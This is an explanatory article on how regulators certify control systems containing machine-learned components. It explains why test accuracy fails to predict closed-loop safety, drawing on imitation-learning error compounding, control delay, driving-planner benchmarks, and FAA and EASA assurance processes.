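# Certifying control systems that contain machine learning: why regulators judge the whole system and not only the model's accuracy

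## What is a learned component in a control loop, and what does certification ask of it?

A control system measures what a machine is doing, compares that with what its designers want, and acts on the difference. Autopilots, cruise controls and automated insulin pumps all do this. Engineers used to write every rule that turns a measurement into an action, and could trace any behaviour back to an equation or a line of code. Some newer systems also contain a learned component, a part whose behaviour engineers fitted to data by machine learning instead of writing its rules. In certification, an authority decides whether a design is safe enough to use, based on evidence that the manufacturer supplies. Much of the vocabulary of certification comes from civil aviation, where a public authority examines each new type of aircraft before it enters service.

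Machine-learning engineers usually report how often a model gets test examples right, but an aviation authority has to decide whether an aircraft might crash. Relating test accuracy to the risk of a crash takes a good deal of engineering, which starts with a description of the control loop that contains the model.

### A car that keeps its lane

A car that keeps itself in a motorway lane does so with a control loop. The sensor is a camera behind the windscreen that takes perhaps twenty pictures a second. From each picture, software estimates how far the car is from the middle of the lane and the angle between the car and the road. The controller uses these estimates to compute a steering command. The actuator, a motor on the steering column, turns the wheels, and the car responds. Control engineers call the system that responds, here the car, the plant. A disturbance is any influence on the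 loop other than the controller's commands, such as a side wind, a patch of ice or glare in the camera.

Then the camera takes the next picture, from wherever the last steering command has left the car. The controller's output has shaped its own next input, and this is what makes the loop closed. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write the general form in three lines:

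xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ)

yₖ = h(xₖ, vₖ)

uₖ = π(yₖ, rₖ)

Here k is the time step, the state x is the car's offset and angle, u is the steering command, w is the disturbance, y is the picture, v is the noise in the picture, and r is the reference, which is the middle of the lane in this example. The function f describes the plant, and h describes the sensor. The controller is π, which people in machine learning call a policy. In the car, π includes the step from picture to estimate.

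A further line, g(x, u) ≤ 0, expresses limits the system must respect. For a car 1.8 metres wide in a lane 3.5 metres wide, the limit might be an offset of 85 centimetres either way from the centre. At 30 metres a second, a car pointing one degree off the direction of the road moves about half a metre sideways every second, so if nothing corrects it, it goes from the centre to the limit in just over a second and a half.

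### Where learning enters the loop

Learning can supply the perception step, the control law, or the model that a controller uses to look ahead.

In perception, a neural network (a large formula whose adjustable numbers, the weights, are set by training) takes the picture and returns the offset and the angle. Hand-written code struggles with this because it is very hard to specify in pixels what a worn lane marking looks like in the rain. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) lists perception in poor visibility and the prediction of good flight paths among the problems that make machine learning attractive for aviation.

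Learning can also produce the control law π itself. Imitation learning fits a network to recorded pairs of state and action from a human driver or from a slower controller that engineers already trust. Reinforcement learning tries out commands, mostly in a simulator, and adjusts the network towards those that earn a higher reward. Schoellig and colleagues tabulate the closed-loop guarantees for each method, and list "none intrinsic" for reinforcement learning without a model of the plant. A more limited use of learning tunes a few of a conventional controller's settings from trial runs, and the controller keeps whatever properties its structure gives it.

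Engineers fit a model of f to predict, for example, how a particular car will respond to steering on a wet road. A planner uses the model to simulate several steering sequences and picks the best one. It may also need a learned forecast of what the lorry in the next lane will do. Errors in the model of the car can be hard to notice because the resulting plan would be sensible for a slightly different car.

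The learned component includes both the network and the routines that prepare its inputs and process its outputs, according to *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), a NASA report intended to inform the US regulator. In the car, these routines might crop the picture, convert pixels to metres and reject an estimate that jumps impossibly far between two frames. They can remove an error or introduce one, so a score for the network alone doesn't measure the whole component that goes into the car.

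### Learned AI and learning AI

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, sorts these systems by whether they still change in service. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) uses "learned AI" for a model that engineers train beforehand and then freeze, and "learning AI" for one that keeps adapting while it operates.

An authority can examine a frozen model much as it examines any other part of a design. If a model keeps changing during operation, its later versions do not exist yet when the authority examines it, so the evidence would have to cover the learning process and every version it might produce. For example, a lane-keeping system that adapted to its owner's habits could gradually drift away from the controller its makers tested.

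A manufacturer may update a frozen model by collecting data in service, retraining the model on the ground and issuing a new version. The FAA expects each new version to go through safety assurance again, which limits how often the manufacturer can issue updates.

Nearly all approval work concerns learned AI. In 2024 the FAA thought regulators might agree on methods for high-criticality learned systems within three to five years. It gave learning AI a lower priority, as a research topic for more than three years to come. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also accepts at first only models trained beforehand on labelled examples. The Aerospace Industries Association (AIA), the trade body of US manufacturers, says current certification will largely suit learned AI, but learning AI will need new regulatory approaches.

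Manufacturers have an interest in the existing rules being good enough. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a research report in the US transport department's repository, recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI. The disagreement is probably smaller than it looks, because the FAA expects its regulations, which mostly specify required results, to work for learned AI but concedes that its detailed guidance for software and complex hardware is inadequate.

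People often use "offline" and "online" learning for the same distinction. The FAA avoids these terms because readers may take "online" to mean connected to the internet. Agogino and colleagues instead use them to distinguish whether the training algorithm processes its examples all at once or one after another.

### Scores on a test set, and safety

Engineers judge a trained model on a test set, a collection of examples with known answers that they kept out of training. Accuracy is the share of those examples that the model gets right. Recall is the share of the objects actually present that the model detects. A model can have high accuracy and low recall. For example, if 50 out of 10,000 pictures contain a stalled car, a model that always reports a clear road has an accuracy of 99.5% and a recall of zero. When the output is a quantity, such as the vehicle's offset in its lane, engineers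 report an average error, often the mean squared error, which squares each error before averaging so that large errors count more.

A low average error can hide a few large errors. Suppose that an estimator is off by 2 centimetres on 9,990 pictures and by a metre on the remaining ten. Its average error is an excellent 2.1 centimetres, but the car has less than a metre to spare on either side.

A test set is also a stand-in for the inputs the model will receive in use, which nobody has yet. Agogino and colleagues therefore ask that the test examples be independent of the training examples and come from the same distribution, and that engineers bound the gap between performance on the training and test sets. Even then, they judge that performance metrics "do not readily relate to safety objectives".

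Safety is a property of the vehicle in its surroundings. Whether a one-metre error hurts anybody depends on the speed, the width of the lane, any lorry alongside, how long the error lasts, and whether a driver or a second system intervenes. These factors are all outside the network, so the same network with the same score would pose very different dangers in a warehouse cart and in a coach on a mountain road.

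A claim of safety therefore has to state the conditions under which it holds, which engineers call the operational design domain. For the car, these might be motorways with painted lines, speeds up to 130 kilometres an hour, and no snow. Agogino and colleagues apply the term to both the whole system and the learned component. The system's domain covers the foreseeable operating conditions, and the component's domain is the range of inputs the designers intend it to handle. The component's domain depends on the system's. If engineers leave low winter sun out of the system's domain, nobody collects pictures of it, and the test score cannot reflect how the component handles it.

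### Who applies, who decides, and what counts as showing compliance

An aircraft design needs a type certificate. Any interested person may apply for one, under a rule that the Aeronautical Repair Station Association, ARSA (2026), reprints in its training material, but the applicant is usually the manufacturer. The application requires little more than a form, a three-view drawing and some preliminary data. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) describes seven phases of the process, from a familiarisation briefing to the type certificate and the production certificate, which covers manufacture.

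Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the applicant must show compliance with every applicable requirement, tell the FAA how it did so, and sign a statement certifying that it has complied. The applicant must also let the FAA carry out any inspection, flight test or ground test needed to determine compliance. This last duty is still in the August 2026 text of the eCFR, the government's online edition of the rules.

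To approve the design, the FAA must then find that it meets the airworthiness requirements, or that other factors compensate for any shortfall and provide an equivalent level of safety, under the rule as given in ARSA (2024). For an aircraft, the agency must also find that "no feature or characteristic makes it unsafe". A design could meet every itemised requirement and still fail the last one, which concerns the aircraft as a whole.

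Many of the rules specify a result but not a method, so the applicant proposes a method, called a means of compliance. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes "acceptable means, but not the only means" for the systems and equipment of large aeroplanes. A new technology may have no accepted means of compliance. The applicant and the agency then work one out for the project and record it in an issue paper.

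Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, took this route with a function that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, using a compact neural network in place of a much heavier computation. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, the company submitted a white paper describing the network, its operational design domain, the training data and procedure, and test results against the function's requirements. Collins and the regulator then agreed how such evidence, including test performance, could satisfy the rules. But Collins had deliberately picked a function in which little could go wrong, since the network only advises and a pilot makes the decision, so the case is a much weaker precedent for a network that steers.

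The FAA treats AI as an algorithm that bears no responsibility, and holds the people who design and maintain it accountable unless the law assigns responsibility elsewhere.

### Failure conditions and how severe they are

A hazard is a situation that could lead to harm, such as a car drifting towards oncoming traffic. Aviation engineers use a narrower term, "failure condition". The FAA defines a failure as an occurrence after which a part no longer functions as intended, including both malfunction and complete loss of function. A failure condition is the resulting state of the whole aeroplane, when that state affects the aeroplane or people and one or more failures or errors contributed to it. The definition also requires assessors to account for the phase of flight, adverse operating conditions, and external events, including disturbances such as gusts and icing.

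Learned components fit this scheme a little awkwardly. The FAA distinguishes failures from errors, which include mistakes in requirements, design or implementation. When a network misreads a faded line, its hardware still works and its weights are exactly what training produced, so the misreading looks more like an existing development error that a particular image exposed. The scheme still covers it, because errors can also cause failure conditions, but the failure rates engineers use for parts that wear out do not describe it well.

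The FAA sorts failure conditions into five classes by their worst effects:

| Class | Effect on the aeroplane and crew | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | No loss of capability, no extra work for the crew | Inconvenience at most |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work, well within the crew's abilities | Some physical discomfort |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or significantly more work | Physical distress, possibly injuries |
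| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | Serious or fatal injuries to a relatively small number of people other than the flight crew |
| Catastrophic | Usually the loss of the aeroplane | Two or more deaths |

The more severe the class, the rarer the condition must be, and for the more severe classes the FAA defines numerically how rare. The class also sets the development assurance level, which determines how rigorously engineers must develop the part, from A for catastrophic conditions down to E. Collins's altitude adviser was at level D.

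The appropriate assurance level depends on the vehicle as much as on the part. On an airliner, a condition that prevents continued safe flight and landing normally counts as catastrophic. For a small drone, the FAA suggests that level D may be appropriate even for systems that could lead to loss of control.

### Item, system, aircraft

Aviation engineers judge the severity of a failure by its effect on the aircraft, which is well above the network in their hierarchy of items, systems and aircraft. An item is a bounded piece of hardware or software that they analyse as a unit. A system combines items and equipment to perform a function, and the aircraft contains the systems. In the car, the lane-estimating software is an item, and the lane-keeping system adds the camera, the controller and the steering motor.

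Engineers derive requirements for the system from those for the vehicle, and requirements for each item from those for the system. "The car must not leave its lane" becomes "the lane-keeping system must hold the offset under 85 centimetres in any wind within its operational design domain", which then becomes limits on the estimator's error and delay. Engineers verify in the opposite order, checking the item against its limits, then the system against its own, and finally the vehicle.

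In conventional software, engineers refine requirements down to the code and can justify each piece of code by a higher requirement. The FAA acknowledges that a learned component breaks these links. No designer can derive thousands of weights from a requirement, or tell which requirement a given weight serves. The FAA also warns that engineers may be unable to identify the component's abnormal behaviour in advance, which undermines the usual analysis of how each part can fail. Its provisional answer is to stress-test the learned component's function heavily, and to run additional tests on the system and the aircraft to see how the component's failures affect them.

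## How can an accurate model make an unsafe system?

Engineers usually score a model in an open-loop test, where they give it recorded inputs and compare its outputs with the known answers. The model's outputs don't affect which input comes next. In a closed-loop test, the outputs drive a real or simulated plant, such as a car. A model can do well in open loop and still crash the car for several largely unrelated reasons, one of which applies even when every answer the model gives is correct.

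### The model's own actions change its inputs

Suppose engineers train the lane-keeping network by imitation, on recordings of a good human driver. The driver rarely strays more than 20 centimetres from the centre, so the recordings contain almost no pictures taken from 60 centimetres out. The test set comes from the same recordings, so it has almost none either. On the road, the network makes a small error and the car ends up 25 centimetres out. The training data contains fewer examples from there, so the network makes a slightly larger error, and the car drifts further out, to positions that neither the training nor the test covered.

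Ross and Bagnell (2010) pointed out in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that imitation learning breaks the usual assumption that test inputs and inputs in use come from the same distribution, because the learned policy influences the inputs it later receives. Engineers call this mismatch distribution shift, and here the network itself causes it. Sampling the human's driving more carefully doesn't help, because the right test inputs depend on the network and engineers can't collect them until they have a network to run.

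*VISTA 2.0* (Amini, Wang et al., 2021) compared two ways of training a car to follow a lane. Some networks learned to imitate human driving from about three hours of recordings. Others learned in a simulator that redrew the recorded scenes from new viewpoints, so the car could start off-centre or at an angle, while a controller that knew the car's exact position supplied the correct steering. Across three kinds of sensor and six driving conditions, the imitation-trained networks had the lower open-loop steering error in 17 of 18 comparisons, but the higher crash rate in simulation in all 18. When the researchers started the car two metres to one side and turned by 30 degrees, the imitation-trained network with an ordinary camera recovered 27% of the time, compared with 90% for the simulator-trained one.

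One of the sensors was an event camera, which reports only changes in brightness. When a car turns, the whole scene shifts, so the recorded input shows how the human was steering. A network can infer the steering from this motion without paying attention to the road, and in open loop it will nearly always be right. In closed loop, the network's own last command causes the motion. On a test track, the event-camera imitator needed 28 interventions on average. Training in a simulator cut this to 18, and to 6.5 when the simulator also made arbitrary turns, so that the network could no longer infer the correct steering from the motion.

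### How small errors compound

Ross and Bagnell also worked out how bad the drift can get. In a task of T steps, e is the average rate at which the imitator picks a different action from the expert, measured on the states the expert visits. Each wrong step adds a penalty of at most 1. If the imitator met only those states, its expected total penalty would be at most T × e.

In the loop, the first mistake may take the imitator somewhere it has no training for. Assume the worst, that it then gets every later step wrong as well. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short version of the argument that treats e as the chance of a mistake at each step. The first mistake comes at step t with probability e(1 − e)ᵗ⁻¹, and it spoils the T − t + 1 steps from there to the end. Adding up over all t gives the expected cost:

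Σ e(1 − e)ᵗ⁻¹ (T − t + 1) ≤ T²e

The inequality holds because there are T terms and none is larger than e × T.

If e = 0.0001 and T = 100, the imitator agrees with the expert 99.99% of the time, and its expected cost on the expert's states is 0.01. In the loop the bound is 1, a hundred times as much. The sum is about 0.5, because the first mistake falls on average halfway through the task and spoils only the remaining half. At twenty pictures a second, those 100 steps last five seconds. Over a minute, or 1,200 steps, the expected cost on the expert's states is 0.12, but the sum is about 69 lost steps.

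This bound is pessimistic for many tasks. But *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) points to problems where the extra cost does grow with the square of T, so no bound that grows more slowly can hold for every task. The paper also proves a second bound, u × T × e, for tasks where mistakes can be corrected. The term u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If a good driver could undo any steering error within five steps, u is about 5 and the bound for the five-second task drops from 1 to 0.05. On a mountain road with no barrier, u might be close to T, and the second bound would be about the same as the first.

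In the second bound, e is the error rate on the states that the imitator visits, which an open-loop test on the expert's recordings does not measure. Ross and colleagues address this with an algorithm called DAgger (dataset aggregation). They let the current imitator drive, ask the expert what it would have done in each state the imitator reached, add those answers to the training data, and train again. With a real vehicle, this requires a place where the imitator can make mistakes safely and an expert willing to correct it repeatedly.

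Later theoretical results are mixed. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) found that the quadratic growth came largely from how people had trained and analysed imitators. With a different training loss, an expert who always acts the same way in the same state, and a single policy for all steps, the number of recordings needed grows in proportion to T. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap between imitator and expert did not widen as the task got longer.

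Steering raises a further difficulty because a steering angle, unlike a button press on a game controller, can be slightly wrong at every step. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) treats the compounding of these errors as a matter of stability, meaning how sensitive the plant is to small changes in its state or input. One would hope that a plant in which small disturbances die out would also absorb small imitation errors.

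A model can copy an expert accurately on recorded data and still perform badly when it controls the system. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) constructed stable systems, with smooth and predictable experts, in which any smooth and predictable imitator's error in the loop becomes exponentially larger than its error on the expert's data as the task gets longer. The proof uses recordings that fit two different plants, each with its own expert. An imitator that copies the recordings well must destabilise one of the two, and the recordings can't be used to determine which one it is controlling. In their simulation of such a system, sending no command at all eventually gave smaller errors than every learned policy they tried.

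These are worst cases, and Foster's walking robot did not have this problem even though its actions are also continuous. Simchowitz and colleagues also found two remedies. Imitators that commit to several actions at a time did better in their simulations, and plain imitation works if the expert's recordings cover a wide enough range of states. The second remedy is consistent with the experience of Amini and colleagues, whose simulator deliberately put the car where a good driver would never have taken it.

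### Errors that bunch together, and errors in the wrong place

The derivation treats mistakes as independent, but in a control loop they tend to come in runs. Consecutive images are nearly identical, so whatever confuses the network, such as a low sun or a stretch of worn paint, affects more than one of them.

Suppose the lane estimator fails on 33 of the 3,300 pictures taken during a drive of just under three minutes. Each time it fails, it estimates that the car is centred and straight, so the controller does nothing, but the car is actually travelling at 30 metres a second and pointing one degree away from the direction of the road. If the failures are scattered, the car moves sideways by 2.6 centimetres each time before the next good picture lets the controller correct it, and the passengers notice nothing. If all 33 failures come in a row, the controller does nothing for 1.65 seconds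 and the car moves sideways by 86 centimetres, past the 85-centimetre limit. The estimator is 99% accurate in both cases. A braking system that misses the same pedestrian in picture after picture has the same problem.

The few large errors that a low average can hide may also occur where they do the most harm. In *CriticalScenes*, Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) tested UniAD, a learned planner that turns camera images into a planned path. On ordinary recordings, its path three seconds ahead was on average 1.77 metres from the human driver's. In scenes that the researchers had altered to put another vehicle on a collision course, its path was 16.77 metres from a safe evasive path. If one scene in 10,000 were of the second kind, the overall average would rise by only 1.5 millimetres. Researchers have therefore searched directly for dangerous states in ACAS Xu, a set of collision-avoidance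 networks for aircraft, and in TaxiNet, a network that keeps a taxiing aircraft on its centreline.

### A correct answer that arrives too late

A network needs time to process a picture, and the camera, the data links and the steering motor add more. By the time the wheels turn, the car has moved on. A simplified model of lane keeping isolates this effect by leaving out the car's heading and inertia:

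x(k+1) = x(k) − K x(k−d)

x(k) is the offset from the centre at step k, and d is the delay in steps. The gain K sets how strongly the controller reacts. With K = 0.5, it corrects by half the measured offset at every step. The estimate of the offset is perfect, but it is d steps old.

To find when the offset dies away, substitute x(k) = zᵏ, which gives zᵈ⁺¹ − zᵈ + K = 0. The loop settles only if every solution z has a size below 1. At the borderline, where the size is exactly 1, the car weaves from side to side for ever at the same width. Solving for that case gives the limit:

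K < 2 cos(dπ / (2d + 1))

The limit falls quickly as the delay grows. The last column below shows what happens to a car that starts 40 centimetres to one side when K = 0.5.

| Delay in steps | K must stay below | Furthest points of successive swings, in centimetres |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 40, then straight back towards the centre |
| 1 | 1 | 40, −10, 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.618 | 40, −30, 22.5, −16 |
| 3 | 0.445 | 40, −50, 60, −71, 84, −97 |

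With a delay of two steps, the car settles. With three, each swing is wider than the last, and the car is out of its lane by step 32. The controller is still steering right after the car has crossed the centre, when it should be steering left.

An accuracy test can't detect this, because it compares the network's answer for each picture with the right one and usually doesn't measure when the answer arrived. If engineers replace the network with a larger one that makes fewer mistakes but takes one step longer to run, a loop that used to settle may start to diverge even though the test score goes up. They can restore stability by lowering K, but the car then responds more slowly to a gust of wind. Whether that slower response is acceptable depends on the wind and the width of the lane.

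### What driving tests have found

Driving researchers have compared open-loop and closed-loop scores more thoroughly than anyone else, because many groups publish both for the same planners. A planner is the part of a self-driving car that decides where to go over the next few seconds.

The best-known comparison is *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023), which used nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. nuPlan's open-loop score measures how closely a planner predicts what the human driver did over the next eight seconds. In the closed-loop test, the planner drives for 15 seconds and loses points for collisions, leaving the road or making no progress. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

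| Planner | How it works | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 55 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 72 |
| IDM | Hand-written rules | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written rules, with simulated options | 42 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | PDM-Closed with a learned correction | 84 | 92 |

The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which was already more than twenty years old, follows the middle of the lane, speeds up towards a target speed and slows down as it nears the vehicle ahead. It predicted the human driver worst of all the planners but drove better than any of the purely learned ones. In one scenario that Dauner and colleagues describe, IDM picked a different lane from the human, which ruined its open-loop score, but it stayed safely on the road. PDM-Open picked the human's lane, but its small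 errors compounded until it drove off the road.

In the last row of the table, PDM-Hybrid has twice the open-loop score of PDM-Closed, but the two drive identically. This is because the simulated car follows only the first two seconds of each planned path, and the learned correction in PDM-Hybrid changes only what comes after that.

Some of IDM's advantage may come from the test itself. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the paper on the nuPlan benchmark, notes that the other cars in the simulation also run a version of IDM, which may favour a planner built on the same assumptions. That can't be the whole explanation, because IDM still came out slightly ahead of the best learned planner, 76 to 73, in a second version of the test where the other cars replay their recorded movements. PDM-Closed's score of 92 deserves more suspicion, because that planner chooses among its options with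 a formula that closely resembles the benchmark's scoring. The simulator also gave every planner perfect knowledge of the road and the traffic, so these results don't measure the effect of perception errors.

Both learned planners and open-loop tests have improved a great deal since then. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gathered published results from two newer benchmarks. NAVSIM is an open-loop benchmark that checks whether a single four-second plan would hit anything, leave the road or make too little progress, using recorded traffic that does not react to the plan. Bench2Drive is a closed-loop benchmark that sends the planner along 220 short routes in a simulator where other vehicles react.

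Wang and colleagues compared rankings with Spearman's rho, which is 1 when two lists have the same order, −1 when the order is reversed, and near 0 when they are unrelated. A useful error measure should have a rho close to −1 with a driving score, since less error should mean better driving. For displacement error, the distance between the planned path and the recorded one, they report −0.36 across seven planners, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. But the seven pairs of figures they print give about −0.14. For NAVSIM's safety-aware score, they found 0.90 across eight planners.

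The samples are tiny. A rough 95% interval runs from −0.88 to 0.54 for the first figure and from 0.53 to 0.98 for the second, so displacement error could still be a fair guide. The two comparisons also cover different sets of planners under different scoring rules. Even with a correlation of 0.90, the order of individual planners can change. SafeDrive scored best of the eight on avoiding collisions and staying on the road, and came third on the NAVSIM score, but it finished fifth in closed loop. DriveSuprim and SparseDriveV2 swapped first and second place.

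The closed-loop score also measures more than safety. It multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for infractions, so a car that stops permanently scores badly even if it hurts no one. Under the rules used for the seven planners, each instance of driving too slowly cuts the score by 30%. Wang and colleagues blame this penalty for SafeDrive's fall, but that doesn't quite fit, because slow driving is reported separately under the rules used for the eight planners. NAVSIM's progress measure tracked the closed-loop score much better (0.83) than its collision measure did (0.45). An authority that wants to know how often a car will crash needs a separate count of crashes.

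Theocharous and colleagues did count collisions. They retrained UniAD and a second learned planner, SparseDrive, on 100 artificial near-collisions, then ran each through 2,000 closed-loop trials on a separate benchmark that sets up collision courses. UniAD's open-loop error on held-out near-collisions fell from 16.77 metres to 1.99, but its closed-loop collision rate fell only from 66.7% to 65.2%. SparseDrive's error rose from 1.97 metres to 2.39, while its collision rate fell from 52.7% to 28.2%. Each planner is compared with its own earlier version, so differences between designs can't explain these changes, though they might explain the results of Wang and colleagues. However, the open-loop error came from only 20 scenarios, which were not the scenes used in the closed-loop trials.

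In the same open-loop tests, Theocharous and colleagues also checked whether the planned path would hit something. That measure improved for both planners, so it correctly predicted the direction of the change, but not how little UniAD would gain. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 114 papers and other resources, similarly concluded that displacement measures alone provide limited evidence of safe driving.

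### When feedback makes up for a mediocre model

Engineers use feedback to correct errors, whether they come from the wind or from a model. Suppose the simplified car now has no delay, and its estimator makes a new random error at every step, with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres. The controller acts on a different error each time, so the errors partly cancel. The variance of the car's position is K/(2 − K) times the variance of the estimate. The car therefore wanders with a standard deviation of under 12 centimetres when K = 0.5, and under 5 when K = 0.1. It stays well within its lane even though the estimator would look poor in a test report.

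Some consistent errors do little harm either. An estimator that always reports half the true offset is wrong by 50% at every step, but this only halves the effective K, so the car returns to the centre more slowly. With a delay of three steps, a similar fault even helps. The perfect estimate with K = 0.5 sent the car out of its lane, but an estimate that is 20% too low reduces the effective K to 0.4, below the limit of 0.445, and the car settles. A constant bias does more harm, because the car settles off-centre by the full amount of the bias. Random errors cancel only when they are independent, and the errors in the run of 33 bad pictures were not.

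Accuracy still has some value as a guide. Wang and colleagues cite a finding from Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, that among models of the same design, open-loop error and closed-loop failures both fall predictably as the models get more data and computing power. The relationship does not hold between different designs. A manufacturer can therefore reasonably use an open-loop score to choose between two versions of its own planner, but an authority would learn much less from using it to compare planners from two manufacturers.

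Engineers can also improve the driving without changing the model. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds software to an existing learned planner, VAD, and leaves its weights unchanged. The software computes several alternatives to the planner's path that make better progress and keep away from other traffic, then discards any that would come too close to another vehicle's predicted position. A lower layer follows the best remaining path and limits the speed when something is near. On the 220 Bench2Drive routes, the driving score rose from 42.26 to 55.89 and collisions fell from 117 to 97, although the model was no more accurate than before. The added software relies on the planner's forecasts of where other vehicles will go, so it inherits any mistakes in them. The 97 collisions on 220 short routes are also still far more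 than an authority could approve.

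## What do aviation regulators require, and why is accuracy not enough for them?

The US rule for aircraft systems requires equipment to perform its intended function and its designer to mitigate any failures to an acceptable level. The FAA calls such rules performance-based because they specify a result rather than a method. They already applied when software first entered aircraft designs.

A test score is mainly evidence of how well a system performs its intended function. For example, a network that processes ten pictures a second to estimate how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centreline might get 99.9% of them right. That is very good performance, but it still means about 36 wrong answers an hour. To address the rest of the rule, the applicant has to find out how large those errors are, whether several occur in a row, and whether the aircraft leaves the taxiway before anything else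 intervenes.

The rule doesn't specify what evidence is enough. For conventional software, the industry settled this with a standard called DO-178C. Learned components don't fit that standard, which causes much of the current difficulty.

### How conventional software gets approved

The US standards body RTCA published DO-178C in 2011. Developers who follow it write requirements in layers and record how each layer links to the next. The table uses invented numbers to compare a simple piece of autopilot software with the taxiing network.

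| Layer | Bank limit in an autopilot | Learned centreline estimator |
|---|---|---|
| System requirement | Never command a bank of more than 30 degrees | Keep the aircraft within 3 metres of the centreline |
| High-level software requirement | The commanded angle stays between −30 and 30 | The estimated offset is within 50 centimetres of the true one |
| Low-level requirement | Above 30, output 30; below −30, output −30 | The network's structure and its trained weights |
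| Source code | Two "if" statements | Loops that multiply inputs by weights and add them up |
| Tests | Inputs of 29, 31 and −31 | Pictures with known offsets |

An assessor can read down the autopilot column to check that the code implements every requirement, and read up it to check that every line of code serves a requirement. Code that serves no requirement may do something nobody asked for, so developers must remove or justify it. They also record which parts of the code run during the tests. If a line never runs, a test or a requirement is missing, or the line is unnecessary.

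DO-178C bases confidence in software on disciplined development, not on a measurement of how often the software fails. It sets more objectives when a failure would be more serious, from 26 at level D to 71 at level A. Aviation therefore relied on evidence about development long before machine learning arrived.

### Where learning breaks the chain

In the right-hand column, nothing connects the high-level requirement to the layer below it. An engineer can explain why the number 30 appears in the bank limiter, but not why a model weight is 0.0173 rather than 0.0170. The FAA describes the learned implementation as the lower-level requirement itself, so designers can't validate it by showing that it covers the requirement above.

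The code that runs a network is ordinary arithmetic, and developers can still trace it to the network's definition. The FAA therefore proposes to treat the model, which it regards as a mathematical function, separately from the implementation, which it calls "entirely traditional". But even a perfect implementation will reproduce any mistakes in the weights.

Measuring which code the tests have run is also much less useful for a neural network. In the bank limiter, an input of 31 runs a line that an input of 29 skips. But a simple network performs the same multiplications and additions on every picture, so a single picture of a dry, empty taxiway can run almost all of its code. Developers could report nearly complete coverage without having tested the network on a wet taxiway.

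The FAA states on its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning that assuring such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". In its roadmap, however, it expects to apply conventional standards for system safety, human factors and software as far as possible. These positions are compatible if conventional methods still cover the code and the aircraft, and new methods cover the model.

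### The FAA's provisional answer

Besides stress tests of the learned item, the FAA suggests testing the system and the aircraft to support the failure analysis. For the taxiing aircraft, engineers could replace the network's output with an offset that freezes, jumps by two metres or drifts slowly, and see whether the aircraft stays within its three-metre limit. They can do this without knowing why the network would produce such an output, but they have to think of each failure first, and a network may fail in a way that nobody tried. The FAA planned research, with results due in late 2025, to collect examples of aberrant behaviour in learned systems so that designers could allow for them.

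The agency also wants the industry to begin with functions whose failure would do little harm, and mentions experimental aircraft and small drones as good places to gain experience. DO-178C provides a more technical reason for starting there. At level D, developers must test the software against its high-level requirements, but they need not trace low-level requirements or source code, so they don't have to provide the traceability that a network lacks.

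Level C does require it, so the step from D to C is much larger for a network than for ordinary software. An authority would learn little about how to take that step from a series of successful level D projects, although both sides would still learn a good deal about data and testing.

For now, the FAA works out what evidence it requires project by project. It doubts that any one guideline could define the right evidence for every application. In 2024 it planned to use the experience of several projects to write position papers on particular uses, with the first due in early 2026. General advisory circulars would come later, but it gave no date for them. Applicants therefore have to invest in a design before they know what evidence the agency will accept, and the FAA concedes that this uncertainty is a barrier to adoption.

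### Learning assurance and the W

EASA has been more willing to write out a general method. In 2021 it published its first guidance for machine learning (Aviation Today, 2021) and proposed to shift part of the assurance from the code to the data and the learning process, an approach it calls learning assurance. It developed the idea in Issue 2 of its concept paper, published in March 2024. Concept papers are not binding, but they show manufacturers what rules EASA intends to write.

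The guidance sorts applications by how much a person still does. At Level 1, the system assists a person who makes the decisions. At Level 2, it decides or acts automatically while a person oversees it. At Level 3, it may operate with little or no human intervention. Collins's altitude adviser would be at Level 1. A network that steers the aircraft itself is at Level 2 or above, so most learned components in control loops are above Level 1, the easiest category.

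Engineers traditionally draw development as a V, with requirements going down one side and verification coming up the other. EASA adds another V for the learning, which makes a W. In the first half, the developers of the taxiing network would describe the operational design domain, including airports, lighting, weather and speeds. They would then collect and label pictures, check that these cover the domain, train the network, and verify it on pictures they had held back. This verification produces the accuracy score, about halfway through the process.

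In the second half, the developers convert the trained network into a form that runs on the aircraft's computer, then verify it again because the conversion can change the function it computes. If the weights lie between −1 and 1 and the onboard computer stores each in eight bits, the stored values are about 0.008 apart, and the weight of 0.0173 becomes roughly 0.0157. Thousands of such changes may have no visible effect, or they may move some estimates by half a metre. A score measured on the training computer applies to the original network, which is not the version installed on the aircraft. The developers then integrate the converted network with the rest of the system and test it against the requirements.

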